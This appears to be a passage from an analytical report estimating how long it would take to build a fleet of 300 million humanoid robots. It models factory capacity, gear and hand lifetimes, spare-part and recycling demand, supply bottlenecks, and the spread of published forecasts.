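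Other commenters objected that robots have many more moving parts for their weight than cars do. Todd replied that lighter parts are easier to handle and that some robots will weigh less than assumed. The parts count suggests a range of 3 to 6 robots per car, so the 50% loss in Todd's calculation may cover the extra assembly work, but it is much too small for precision gears.

### Planned capacity and actual output

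Humanoid makers produce far fewer robots than their stated capacities. Figure's *BotQ* gives the capacity of its first line as 12,000 robots a year. The reference output would need more than 8,000 such lines, 100 lines like the one at Fremont, or ten sites like the one planned in Texas.

| Site | Stated capacity (robots a year) | Status or reported output |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla, Fremont | 1 million | several hundred a week in August 2026 |
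| Tesla, Texas | 10 million in the long term | under construction |
| Agility, RoboFab | more than 10,000 | an estimated 150–500 a year |

According to Lambert, Tesla built a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter of 2026 and several hundred a week in August. At 500 a week, Tesla would build 26,000 a year, less than 3% of the Fremont line's official planned capacity of 1 million. Managers reportedly want an automated line that can build more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year and eventually about 20,000 a week, which would match the planned capacity.

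Musk said in October that Tesla had installed the "vast majority" of the line and would probably need "a year, maybe longer" to reach the full rate (Owens, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*, 2026). In its third-quarter update, Tesla described Fremont as an "Early Ramp", gave neither a capacity nor a production rate, and warned that the robot's design and production methods could still change (EconoTimes, *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target*, 2026). A design change can mean replacing tools and requalifying suppliers.

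Tesla's record is a reason to expect delays. In January 2025, Musk said the company would build 10,000 Optimus robots that year, but a year later he admitted that none were doing useful work. The Cybertruck took over a year to reach meaningful volume after first production, even though Tesla had years of experience with cars. Most of the robots Tesla now builds stay inside the company for testing, training and data collection, and it plans to sell a later, more durable version. Part of the gap between capacity and output may therefore be deliberate, since Tesla has little reason to build a million robots before that version is ready.

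## Robot lifetimes and replacement

Robots wear out, so factories have to keep building them even after the fleet reaches its full size. Keeping 300 million robots at work takes 100 million new ones a year if each lasts three years, 43 million if each lasts seven, and 30 million if each lasts ten. Nobody knows which of these lifetimes is realistic, because most of the world's humanoids are less than two years old.

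### How service life limits the fleet

If factories build the same number of robots every year and every robot lasts exactly L years, the robots in use on any given day are the ones built in the last L years. The fleet can therefore never exceed annual output times service life. Factories that build 40 million robots a year, each lasting seven years, can support a fleet of at most 280 million, however long they keep producing.

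With a fixed life like this, nothing retires at first, and the fleet grows in a straight line:

fleet after t years = annual output × t, until t reaches L

A second model assumes that a constant fraction of the fleet, 1/L, fails each year regardless of age. The average life is still L years, but some robots fail in their first month and others last for decades. Failures rise as the fleet grows, until they equal output and growth stops. The limit is again annual output times L, but the fleet approaches it ever more slowly:

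fleet after t years = annual output × L × (1 − e^(−t/L))

Solving for t gives the time needed to reach a particular fleet:

time = −L × ln(1 − fleet ÷ (annual output × L))

If factories build 100 million robots a year and robots last seven years on average, the fleet eventually levels off at 700 million. It reaches 300 million after 3.9 years, by which time factories have built 392 million robots and 92 million have failed.

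| Robots built a year | Average life | Largest possible fleet | Time to 300 million, fixed life | Time to 300 million, constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 3 years | 300 million | 3 years | never quite (285 million after 9 years) |
| 100 million | 7 years | 700 million | 3 years | 3.9 years |
| 100 million | 10 years | 1 billion | 3 years | 3.6 years |
| 40 million | 3 years | 120 million | never | never |
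| 40 million | 7 years | 280 million | never | never |
| 40 million | 10 years | 400 million | 7.5 years | 13.9 years |

Service life has little effect on the build time when output is high and robots last at least seven years. But at an output of 40 million a year, the fleet can reach 300 million if robots last ten years, but not if they last seven.

Factories that can build 100 million robots a year would complete the reference fleet quickly, but if robots last seven years, more than half of that capacity would then sit idle unless the fleet kept growing. Investors who expected this might build fewer factories and accept a slower start. Even replacement alone would need a much larger parts industry than today's. Building 43 million robots a year with six planetary reducers each would take 257 million reducers a year, 86 times present output.

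### Replacement while output is growing

In a fast-growing industry, most robots are young, so few need replacing. If output doubles every T years and every robot lasts exactly L years, the robots retiring today were built L years ago, when output was smaller by a factor of 2^(L/T). Replacements therefore take up this share of output:

replacement share = 2^(−L/T)

If every robot lasts seven years and output doubles every year, replacements take 1/128 of output, or less than 1%. If robots instead fail at a constant rate, the share is much larger, because new robots fail too. It is then 1 ÷ (1 + 0.69 × L/T), where L is the average life and T is the doubling time, which gives 17% for the same life and growth.

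| Output doubles every | Fixed life, 3 years | Fixed life, 7 years | Fixed life, 10 years | Constant failure rate, average 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 13% | 0.8% | 0.1% | 17% |
| 2 years | 35% | 9% | 3% | 29% |
| 5 years | 66% | 38% | 25% | 51% |
| no growth, once the fleet has levelled off | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Replacing old robots takes up a large share of production only once growth slows. Suppose output doubles every year until it reaches 100 million and then stays constant, and each robot lasts exactly seven years. In the first year after output reaches 100 million, fewer than 2 million robots retire. In the fourth year 12.5 million retire, in the sixth 50 million, and from the seventh onwards every new robot replaces an old one. A company that judged demand by its early sales could easily mistake first purchases for permanent demand.

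Statistics on industrial robot arms show the same effect. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026) reports that factories installed more than 600,000 arms in 2025 and that the number in use grew by 9% to 5 million. The number in use a year earlier was 4.66 million, according to IFR's *Executive summary World Robotics 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025), so 9% growth added about 420,000 arms. This means that roughly 180,000 arms were retired, equal to 30% of installations. The formula gives 33%, using the 12-year life that the federation assumes and a doubling time of 7.5 years, based on the roughly 2.5-fold growth in installations between 2014 and 2024. If installations stopped growing at 600,000 a year, the number of arms in use would level off at 7.2 million, and all new arms would then be replacements.

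### Rated hours of gears

Todd assumes that a robot lasts three years working around the clock, or about 26,000 hours. Nikolic gives an average life of seven years, with a range of five to ten, but doesn't specify the hours worked. If Nikolic's robots work single shifts, at 2,000 hours a year, they would last 14,000 hours. Todd's robot would then work nearly twice as many hours, despite lasting fewer years.

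Neither assumption is based on data from humanoids that have worn out, so the rated life of their parts is a useful check. In a strain wave gear, the part that normally wears out first is the bearing on the wave generator, the spinning oval that flexes the thin steel cup. According to Harmonic Drive's catalogue *Gear Units CSF-2UP*, 10% of these bearings in the standard series fail within 7,000 hours at rated load and speed, and half fail within 35,000 hours. For a stronger series, the figures are 10,000 and 50,000 hours. Nabtesco's *Precision Reduction Gear RV* gives a rated life of 6,000 hours for the cycloidal reducers in industrial arms, and ROBOTIS, which makes actuators for smaller robots, rates its reducers at 7,000 hours.

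| Lifetime | Hours | Years at one shift (2,000 hours a year) | Years of continuous work (8,760 hours a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nabtesco reducer, rated life | 6,000 | 3 | 0.7 |
| Harmonic Drive, 10% of bearings failed | 7,000 | 3.5 | 0.8 |
| Nikolic's seven years, if at one shift | 14,000 | 7 | 1.6 |
| Todd's three years of continuous work | 26,280 | 13 | 3 |
| Harmonic Drive, half of bearings failed | 35,000 | 17.5 | 4 |
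| Harmonic Drive, stronger series, half failed | 50,000 | 25 | 5.7 |

The two Harmonic Drive lifetimes also help in choosing between the retirement models. If every bearing lasted equally long, 10% and 50% would fail at the same time. With a constant failure rate, half the bearings would take 6.6 times as long to fail as the first 10%. The catalogue's ratio is 5, so gear bearings behave much more like they have a constant failure rate than a fixed lifetime.

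The more gears a robot has, the more likely it is that one will fail early. If a robot has twelve strain wave gears and each has a 90% chance of surviving 7,000 hours, the chance that all twelve survive is only 28%. Most robots would need at least one new gear within ten months of continuous work at rated load.

Real joints seldom run at rated load for long, and a lighter load extends a gear's life considerably. Harmonic Drive (2014) gives this formula:

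gear life = rated life × (rated speed ÷ average speed) × (rated torque ÷ average torque)³

A gear lasts eight times as long at half its rated torque as it does at the full rating, and about half as long at 25% above the rating. A designer can therefore make a robot last much longer by fitting slightly stronger gears, though this adds weight.

Collisions are harder to design for, and a robot that works among people and furniture will have more of them than an industrial arm, which rarely hits anything. The gear's thin cup bends twice for every turn of the wave generator, and Harmonic Drive allows it only 10,000 bends under the heavy shock of a collision or emergency stop. At 2,000 turns a minute, a shock lasting 0.15 seconds uses ten of those bends, so the gear can take about a thousand such shocks. A robot that hit something that hard three times a day would reach the limit in under a year.

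When wear depends on hours of use, the number of robots replaced each year depends on how much work they do rather than how many there are. A fleet of 300 million robots working one shift does 600 billion hours of work a year. If each robot lasts Todd's 26,280 hours, about 23 million would wear out each year. A fleet of 68 million working continuously could do the same work with the same number of replacements. The smaller fleet needs far less metal to build initially, so buyers have good reason to run their robots for long hours.

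### Experience with working robots

Industrial arms last much longer than the rated life of their gears. The International Federation of Robotics assumes that each arm works for exactly 12 years and is then retired, which is the fixed-life model (Müller, 2025, *World Robotics 2025*). A pilot study with large manufacturers in 2000 found that the average might be closer to 15 years. An arm that works two shifts for 12 years runs for 48,000 hours, eight times the rated life of a Nabtesco reducer. Running at about half the rated torque would explain the difference if Nabtesco's reducers follow a rule similar to Harmonic Drive's for how life depends on torque. Owners also replace worn parts, which extends the arm's life.

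Humanoids may not last as long as industrial arms, which are heavy machines bolted to the floor. A humanoid has to keep its joints light, and it sometimes falls over. Müller also expects low-cost robots to last less than five years. Price affects how long a robot is worth repairing. Todd thinks a robot could eventually cost roughly $2,000, and a technician's visit could cost a large part of that, while the owner of an expensive arm will pay for several repairs.

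Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* is one of the few published records of a humanoid in regular factory work. The company's second-generation robot loaded sheet metal at a plant in South Carolina, working ten-hour shifts on weekdays. It ran for more than 1,250 hours and took an estimated 1.2 million steps. It had few hardware failures, and the forearm failed most often. These results are encouraging, but Figure chose what to publish, and 1,250 hours is only seven and a half months at one shift a day, or less than 5% of the life Todd assumes.

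Figure then retired every robot of that generation because it had released a newer one. Owners may often retire early fleets for the same reason, since a better model can make a robot worth replacing long before its joints wear out. If owners scrapped their robots every two years, keeping 300 million at work would take 150 million new ones a year. Some of the old robots would go to second owners, though, and others could get new computers or hands.

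Tesla has also had trouble with durability. In July 2025, DIGITIMES reported overheating joint motors and short-lived transmission parts in Optimus. More than a year later, Elon Musk moved the first customer deliveries to late 2027, citing the hands, durability and the AI, according to *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026).

### Hands that wear out in weeks

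Hands wear out much sooner than the rest of the robot. A manager at a Chinese robot company told 彭 (*人形机器人的寿命短板*, 2026) that one supplier's hands broke after lifting 5 kg about 50 times. The supplier called this an isolated case and said its hands had survived up to a million cycles in loaded tests. The manager thought the failure forgivable because a pair cost less than 10,000 yuan (about $1,400).

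In the same article, the head of robot development at Geek+, a maker of warehouse robots, said that leading hands last 300,000 to 500,000 grasps and that a warehouse robot makes 8,000 to 10,000 a day. At that rate, the hands would last one to two months. Even the supplier's best test result, a million cycles, equals about four months of this work. To last seven years, a hand would have to survive at least 20 million grasps, 40 times the upper estimate of 500,000.

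Those were fairly simple hands. In *十几万元的灵巧手寿命最多几个月 业界如何打破不耐用“魔咒”？* (杨, 2026), the chairman of a company that makes hands with 20 to 30 independent movements says such hands cost from over 100,000 to several hundred thousand yuan and last a few weeks to two or three months in continuous industrial work. The company sells a remedy, so it has a reason to stress the problem, but its estimate is close to the one from Geek+. Chinese competition is making hands cheaper, but *Robot hands get cheaper, but factories still want proof* (Wang, 2026) reports that developers have yet to prove that multi-finger hands can do industrial tasks reliably at a competitive cost.

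Many robots could avoid the problem by using simpler hands. The Geek+ manager said two-finger grippers have essentially no lifetime problem, though they can't pick up everything in a large warehouse. Geek+ chose three fingers for its own robot, partly because fewer fingers leave room for sturdier motors and cables. Household robots would also put less strain on their hands. At 500 grasps a day, a hand that can make 400,000 grasps would last just over two years.

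### The dispute over maintenance costs

Todd assumes that annual maintenance costs a third of a robot's purchase price, or $3,300 for a $10,000 machine. Over three years this roughly doubles the hardware cost, from about $0.40 to $0.80 per hour of work.

A commenter with experience of automated factories in Mexico objected that servicing would cost far more. The commenter said that when a motor or touch sensor fails there, the owner often has to pay for two technicians to fly in and stay for three days. Todd replied that a robot with an average life of only three years shouldn't need much maintenance, and that once robots were common, repair shops would be as numerous as those for cars. If maintaining the robots for longer proved worthwhile, they would last longer and cost less per year. Todd also guessed that car owners spend less than 10% of the purchase price on maintenance each year.

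The commenter used the comparison with cars to argue that constant use would greatly increase maintenance costs. An average American car covers 45,000 miles in three years, but one driven 20 hours a day would cover about a million, 22 times as far, and might need two engines and three transmissions. Maintenance would then cost 220% of the purchase price instead of 10%. The commenter added that an office photocopier also costs about $10,000 and contains motors, cameras and computers, and that one run day and night would need frequent repairs.

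The 220% is too high as a forecast of spending, since owners would replace a $10,000 robot rather than pay $22,000 a year to maintain it. At that rate of wear, they would buy a new one at least once a year. The starting figure is also uncertain. If car owners spend 3% of the purchase price a year, the same scaling gives 66%, twice Todd's allowance. The commenter's basic argument still holds, because a robot in continuous use goes through many years of ordinary wear in a single year.

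The reports on hands support the commenter for now. A warehouse robot that needed a $1,400 pair every two months would go through $8,400 of hands a year, which is 42% of the price of a $20,000 robot and more than Todd allows for all maintenance. But Todd was describing robots after a large scale-up, when hands should be cheaper and last longer, so today's failures don't prove the commenter right.

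### Adding spare parts to demand

A robot with a broken hand may need a new hand or only a new cable inside it. The company in 杨's report plans a hand whose tendon cables owners can change in three minutes at almost no cost. If that works, wear in its hands would create hardly any demand for metal or motors, whereas the demand for parts would be very large if a factory had to replace the whole hand.

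Total demand for a part includes the parts in new robots and the spares for the existing fleet:

parts a year = new robots × parts per robot + fleet × parts per robot ÷ average part life

The table applies the second half of this formula to the reference fleet. It uses Harmonic Drive's gear lifetime of 35,000 hours at rated load, so lighter loads would reduce the number of spares.

| Part and use | Parts per robot | Average part life | Spares a year for 300 million robots | Parts in 100 million new robots |
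|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, today's warehouse life | 2 | 2 months | 3.6 billion | 200 million |
| Hands, if they lasted a year | 2 | 1 year | 600 million | 200 million |
| Strain wave gears, continuous work | 12 | 4 years | 900 million | 1.2 billion |
| Strain wave gears, one shift | 12 | 17.5 years | 206 million | 1.2 billion |

A fleet of this size would not be feasible if hands lasted only two months. The reference fleet would need 3.6 billion new hands every year. 杨 cites a forecast by the Chinese research firm GGII that sales of dexterous hands in China will pass 430,000 in 2030, less than one eight-thousandth of that number. The demand is less extreme by weight. At 0.7 kg each, the hands would weigh 2.5 million tonnes, as much as 36 million whole robots. The harder problem would be making the tiny motors and gears inside them.

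Spare gears matter most once the fleet has stopped growing. If robots last seven years, the 43 million replacements built each year would contain about 510 million strain wave gears. A fleet working continuously at rated load would need another 900 million a year as spares, so repair shops would use more gears than robot factories would. The pattern is similar for batteries because heavily used robots can wear out a pack every year.

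Todd's maintenance allowance gives a comparable result for the whole robot. If half of the 33% pays for parts and the rest for labour, owners of 300 million robots would buy parts worth about 50 million robots each year, slightly more than the 43 million robots they replace. Repairs can still reduce total demand if they extend a robot's life. Raising the average life from seven to ten years saves about 13 million new robots a year, so the repairs save material as long as they use fewer parts than those robots would contain.

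### Recycling retired robots

Retired robots contain the same metals that new ones need. Once the fleet stops growing, as many robots retire each year as are built, so recycling reduces the need for mined metal by the share that recyclers recover. If robots last seven years, the 43 million replacements built each year contain about 257,000 tonnes of copper. At today's recovery rate of roughly half, mines would have to supply about 129,000 tonnes of that.

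While the fleet is growing, there are few old robots to recycle. If every robot lasts seven years and factories build the reference fleet in three, none will have retired by then, so recycling will provide no material. If robots instead fail at a constant rate, 92 million of the 392 million built in the first 3.9 years will have failed by then. Recovering half the copper in the failed robots would provide about 12% of the copper needed to build all 392 million.

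| Growth in output (fixed life of seven years) | Metal from old robots, if recyclers recover 50% | Metal from old robots, if recyclers recover 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every year | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Doubling every two years | 4% | 8% |
| Doubling every five years | 19% | 34% |
| None, once the fleet has levelled off | 50% | 90% |

The same effect makes recycling look less effective than it is in some published rates. *The Physics of Sustainability* (2025) gives a rate of 24% for metals in the European Union and 12% for all materials. These figures appear to be the share of the materials used in Europe that comes from recycled waste. That share stays low while the amount of metal in buildings and machines keeps growing, even if recyclers recover most of what people discard.

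Recycling could help most with magnets. Building 100 million robots a year takes about as many tonnes of magnets as the world now makes annually, but replacing 43 million a year takes 129,000 tonnes. If recyclers recovered 90% of the material, the fleet would need 13,000 tonnes of new magnet material a year. Ordinary scrapyards can't do this, because shredders break the brittle magnets into powder that clings to the steel. Recyclers would have to remove the motors first, which would be easier if manufacturers made them easy to take apart and robots did the dismantling.

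## How long the whole build would take

Under moderate assumptions, a working fleet of 300 million robots would take about eight years to build, starting when buyers want every robot that factories can make. Favourable assumptions shorten that to about six years, and unfavourable ones lengthen it to 15 or more. Most of the time is spent expanding production. Once factories make 100 million robots a year, they usually need another one to three years to complete the fleet.

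### From 16,000 robots a year to 100 million

Raising output from 16,000 humanoids in 2025 to 100 million a year means multiplying it by 6,250, or doubling it 12.6 times. If output doubles every year, that takes 12.6 years.

Robots built during those years also count towards the fleet. When output grows at a steady rate, their number is roughly:

robots built on the way = 1.44 × final yearly output × doubling time in years

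The last column of the table assumes that output stays at 100 million a year once it gets there, and that each robot lasts exactly seven years.

| Growth in output | Time to reach 100 million a year | Robots built on the way | Time to a fleet of 300 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold every year | 3.8 years | 43 million | 6.4 years |
| Doubling every six months | 6.3 years | 72 million | 8.6 years |
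| Doubling every year | 12.6 years | 144 million | 14.2 years |
| Doubling every two years | 25 years | 289 million | 26 years |
| 30% a year | 33 years | 381 million | 33 years |

The starting figure matters much less than the growth rate, because if it is off by a factor of two, the result changes by only one doubling time. Counterpoint Research (2026) forecasts more than 50,000 robots for 2026, which would leave 11 doublings. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) gives the highest half-year count, over 40,000 for China alone, or 97% of the world total. That implies about 82,000 a year worldwide, which would leave 10.2 doublings.

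Humanoid shipments rose from 5,100 in the first half of 2025 to 19,100 in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026), which is a doubling every 6.3 months. Denain and Rivière calculate that the same trend would lead to about 75 million humanoids a year by 2031, but they consider it a poor guide because doubling output is much easier from a few hundred robots than from half a million, and because most buyers so far want robots for research or marketing. In Counterpoint Research's breakdown, entertainment, performance, research and data collection took more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026, while manufacturing took 13% and warehouses 5%.

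Market forecasters expect slower growth. TechNode reports a projection of 60,000 shipments in 2026 and 500,000 in 2030, and IDC (2026) forecasts just over 510,000 for 2030. Fortune (2026) reports that Bank of America expects 90,000 in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030. If growth continued at the same rates after 2030, output would reach 100 million a year in about 2040 under the projection in TechNode and in about 2037 under Bank of America's. Nikolic's middle scenario also has 100 million in 2040. But these forecasts are for robots that improve and find buyers gradually, so they are little help in estimating how fast factories could expand if a capable robot suddenly went on sale.

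### The input that allows the fewest robots

A single growth rate hides the differences between inputs. Reducers start from a very low ceiling, but factories can expand output quickly. Memory starts from a high ceiling and grows slowly. Since every robot needs all of its parts, output in any year is the smallest number that any one input allows:

robots a year = the lowest of all the inputs' ceilings

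Each input has a starting ceiling, a delay before new capacity arrives, and a growth rate after that:

ceiling after t years = starting ceiling, while t is less than the delay

ceiling after t years = starting ceiling × (yearly growth)^(t − delay), from then on

As an example, suppose that demand takes off at the end of 2027 and that three inputs matter: assembly lines, reducers and memory.

| Input | Starting ceiling (robots a year) | Delay | Growth after the delay |
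|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly lines | 200,000 | 1 year | 5 times a year |
| Reducers | 500,000 | 1 year | 3 times a year |
| Memory | 31 million | 2 years | 1.25 times a year |

The figure of 200,000 is Denain and Rivière's projection of humanoid output at the end of 2027. One year is the usual time to open a factory in China. Fivefold growth is a little faster than any wartime case they list, but assembly lines are the easiest of the three inputs to copy. For reducers, a one-year delay followed by two years of output tripling each year gives nine times the present output by the end of 2030. That is just under the 10 to 30 times they consider plausible after a jump in demand.

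The memory figures are the least certain. They assume that each robot needs 128 GB, that robot makers can initially buy a tenth of the world's 40 exabytes, and that their supply then grows by 25% a year. The industry's capacity grows by only 10 to 15% a year, so robot makers would have to take a growing share.

The table shows the ceilings in millions of robots a year. Output stops growing at 100 million.

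| Years after demand takes off | Assembly lines | Reducers | Memory | Output | Limited by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 31 | 0.2 | assembly lines |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 31 | 1 | assembly lines |
| 3 | 5 | 4.5 | 39 | 4.5 | reducers |
| 4 | 25 | 13.5 | 49 | 13.5 | reducers |
| 5 | over 100 | 40.5 | 61 | 40.5 | reducers |
| 6 | over 100 | over 100 | 76 | 76 | memory |
| 7 | over 100 | over 100 | 95 | 95 | memory |
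| 8 | over 100 | over 100 | over 100 | 100 | chosen output |

Assembly lines limit output for nearly three years, reducers for the next two and a half, and memory after that. Output reaches 100 million a year after 7.2 years, by which time factories have built about 205 million robots. The fleet reaches 300 million after 8.2 years, in early 2036.

Memory is a problem here partly because nobody has much reason to prepare for the demand. A memory factory that opens in year six has to be approved around year four, when robots would use only 1.7 exabytes a year, or about 4% of the 2026 supply. Manufacturers that have been through past crashes in the memory market might not build for so little demand. Robot makers could avoid the problem by signing long contracts early or by putting less memory in each robot.

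The example could easily have used magnets instead of memory. If robot makers could buy a fifth of present magnet output, they would have enough for 21 million robots a year. To supply 100 million robots a year after 7.2 years, total magnet output would have to grow by about 8% a year, close to its average growth rate since 2015, if other buyers' use stayed flat. Their use will probably grow, because electric cars and wind turbines need more magnets every year.

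### Past jumps in demand

Denain and Rivière studied cases where demand for a complicated product suddenly jumped. For each case, they compared how fast output grew each year before and after the jump.

| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 times | 4.65 times | 4.7 |
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times | 2.2 |
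| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times | 1.7 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 times | 1.7 times | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times | 1.4 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 times | 1.32 times | 1.2 |

A jump in demand is estimated to multiply yearly growth by 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. This range excludes rubber, which was above it, and drones, which were below it.

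To apply this to humanoids, they assume that the doubling time lengthens from six months to nine by the end of 2027, which means output grows by a factor of 2.5 a year. Multiplying that by 1.4 to 2.2 gives a factor of 3.5 to 5.5 a year. Three years at those rates would take output from 200,000 to between 10 and 30 million by the end of 2030.

The weak step is multiplying humanoid growth by the fighter-plane ratio. Fighter-plane output was growing slowly before the war, and multiplying its annual growth factor by 2.2 brought it to 2.8. Humanoid output is assumed to be growing 2.5 times a year before the jump, from a tiny base, so the same ratio takes it to 5.5 times a year, faster than anything in the table. Wartime governments could also order whole industries to change products, which robot makers can't do. On the other hand, a robot that could do most manual work might be worth far more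 to its buyers than any product in the table, which would attract heavy investment.

Denain and Rivière's final ranges are lower because they also consider factories and reducers. If demand jumps at the end of 2027, companies spend much of 2028 building capacity, which leaves about two years of production at full speed. They judge that 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would require unusual luck, especially with reducers, and probably simple hands. The three-input example reaches 4.5 million by then, between their two lower ranges.

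Denain and Rivière's estimates stop in 2030, when output would still be far below the reference output. The dates below come from extending those estimates at two growth rates assumed for this report.

| Output at the end of 2030 | Their judgement | Fleet of 300 million if output then doubles yearly | Fleet of 300 million if output then triples yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5–3 million | clearly achievable | August 2037 to August 2038 | 2036 |
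| 5–10 million | plausible | late 2035 to late 2036 | 2035 |
| 15 million | unusually lucky | mid-2035 | late 2034 |

A tenfold difference in 2030 output moves the completion date by only two or three years. Growth in the 2030s matters more, and there is even less evidence about that. If output grew by only 30% a year from 5 million, the fleet wouldn't reach 300 million until 2042.

### Why other estimates run from one year to twenty

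Todd thinks converted car plants could bring output to a billion robots a year in under five years. Output would have to grow tenfold every year from the 10,000 a year that Todd assumed at the time. Without the car plants, Todd estimates it would take 17 years, with output doubling every year. Todd treats the 30% annual growth that many large companies have sustained as a lower bound on the growth rate.

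A commenter in the online discussion of Todd's essay also estimated that reaching a billion robots would take about five years, given a human effort on the scale of the Second World War. The commenter based this on output of combat aircraft, which rose roughly tenfold in the first year or two and then doubled every year. But that history supports tenfold growth for only a couple of years. If humanoid output grew tenfold for two years from 16,000 and then doubled yearly, it would reach 100 million after eight years and a billion after about 11. Todd replied that wartime industry never managed five years of tenfold growth, but that profit margins of 90% or more on early robots would give companies a huge incentive to try.

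Dengi.ua's *1 Billion AI-Powered Robots and a Doubling of the Global Economy*, a second-hand report, attributes a forecast of the same order to Elon Musk: between 100 million and a billion humanoids within five years. Starting from 50,000 a year, output would have to grow about fivefold every year to build the lower number and more than eightfold to build the higher one.

At the other extreme, the reader of Todd's essay expects mass production to take 20 years, but doesn't say how many robots a year that means. If it means a billion, output would grow by about 80% a year, only slightly slower than in Todd's estimate without car plants.

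| Estimate | Time | Yearly growth implied | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commenter, with superintelligent AI in charge | about 1 year to a billion a year | 100,000 times | AI removes most delays |
| Todd, converted car plants | under 5 years to a billion a year | at least 10 times | car factories and suppliers can make robots |
| Commenter, wartime effort | about 5 years to a billion a year | 10 times | early wartime growth continues |
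| Musk | 5 years to a fleet of 100 million to 1 billion | 5 to 8 times | not given |
| Todd, no car plants | 17 years to a billion a year | 2 times | growth like Tesla's best years |
| Todd's reader | 20 years | about 1.8 times, if to a billion a year | precision parts stay close to handmade for years |

The five-year and twenty-year estimates differ mainly in what they assume about precision parts. If existing car factories and their suppliers can make a humanoid's gears, screws and sensors, the initial limit on production is tens or hundreds of millions of robots a year, and the delay is mostly from refitting plants. If they can't, the initial limit is 500,000 a year, and reducer output has to double 7.6 times to supply 100 million. At one doubling a year, that alone takes almost eight years. Based on today's figures, the lower starting point looks more likely, but the twenty-year estimate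 also assumes that the parts can't move to mass production quickly. Schaeffler's formed gears suggest that this is too pessimistic for gears, though it may be right for dexterous hands.

People also disagree about how much superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, would speed up the build. The same commenter guessed that it could bring output to a billion robots a year within about a year. In the commenter's example, the AI studies two decades of data from carmakers and robot companies, takes a week to produce a plan for refitting factories, and has them making a million robots a year after six months. Todd guesses that superintelligence would make the expansion 2 to 10 times faster than in the past, which would cut the 17 years to between 1.7 and 8.5 years.

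One year looks too short to reach a billion robots unless AI also invents very different ways of making things. A new factory takes at least six months to build even in China, and a chip factory takes longer, so a year leaves time for one or two rounds of construction. Better planning would prevent mistakes and let companies build every part of the supply chain at once. But they would still need grinding machines or forming presses, which have to be made in factories of their own and then installed.

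### Robots that build robots

Capable robots could assemble other robots, run machine tools and build factories. In the three-input example, this would raise growth rates and shorten some delays. Denain and Rivière leave this effect out because it matters only after people have put many capable robots to work.

Forethought estimates how fast the number of robots could double once machines do all physical work and AI directs them. One calculation starts with American manufacturers, whose yearly output is worth about half as much as their buildings and equipment. At that rate, equipment could reproduce its own value in about two years, and better management by AI might cut this to one. A second calculation uses the time a robot would take to pay for itself, which is five months for a robot that might cost $100,000 and do $240,000 of work a year by running day and night. Adding the cost of new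 factories raises that to one or two years, and cheaper planning by AI brings it back to about one. In practice, Forethought expects the first doublings to take a few years each.

Robots that double in number every year by building more robots wouldn't speed up the early years much, because the assembly lines and reducer supply in the example grow faster than that. The gain comes later, if robots get cheaper as output grows. Forethought expects the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. Starting at one doubling a year, the 12.6 doublings needed to reach 100 million robots a year would take 8.2 years if the pace doubles after every five, 5.7 years if it doubles after every three, and two years if it doubles after every one.

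Those times assume that robots help from the beginning, when there are too few of them to help much. More than 10 million people make vehicles and vehicle parts, and the fleet in the example doesn't reach 10 million until near the end of the fourth year. Fewer robots could match those workers by working all night, but most of the early fleet would have to go to factories instead of paying customers. Speeding up only some inputs also has a limited effect. If robots raised the growth of assembly lines to tenfold a year and of reducers to fivefold, the fleet would still take about 7.5 years to complete, down from 8.2, because memory would limit output sooner.

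### Which assumptions change the date most

The three-input example takes 8.2 years. The table shows how that time changes when one assumption changes and the others stay the same. It lists the assumptions by how much time the slower case adds, from most to least.

| Assumption | Slower case | Years to 300 million | Faster case | Years to 300 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of assembly lines (5 times a year, or a doubling every 5 months) | doubling every year | 11.6 | 10 times a year | 8.2 |
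| Growth of reducer output (3 times a year) | 2 times a year | 10.2 | 5 times a year | 7.8 |
| Service life (exactly 7 years) | 3 years | 10.2 | 10 years | 8.2 |
| Memory (128 GB each, supply growing 25% a year) | supply grows 12% a year | 9.6 | 64 GB each | 7.9 |
| Design (22 reducers) | 3.5 times as many, for complex hands | 9.1 | a third as many | 7.8 |

An unfavourable change in any one of these inputs delays the fleet by one to three years, while a favourable change saves less than six months because another input soon becomes the limit. Unlimited assembly lines, for example, would hardly help, since the supply of reducers would limit production from the second year. All five favourable changes together cut the time to 6.3 years. About two of those years are spent building at the full rate of 100 million robots a year, so finishing sooner would need even more factories. All five unfavourable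 changes together lengthen the time to about 15 years.

How fast factories multiply has the largest effect on the build time, and that rate has no obvious lower limit. If the number of assembly lines grew by 30% a year after the first year, building the fleet would take 24 years, longer than a reader of Todd would expect.

Service life affects the total build time as much as reducer growth does, although it has no effect on how quickly production expands. If robots last three years, factories have to run at the full 100 million a year for three years before the fleet is complete, because earlier robots are retiring. If robots instead fail at a constant rate, with an average life of seven years, the build takes 9.2 years rather than 8.2.

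With 64 GB of memory in each robot, factories reach an output of 100 million robots a year after 5.8 years instead of 7.2, but the fleet is complete only three months sooner, because most of the extra robots are built in a short period near the end. Robot makers can choose how much memory to fit, but not how long a gear factory takes to start making good gears.

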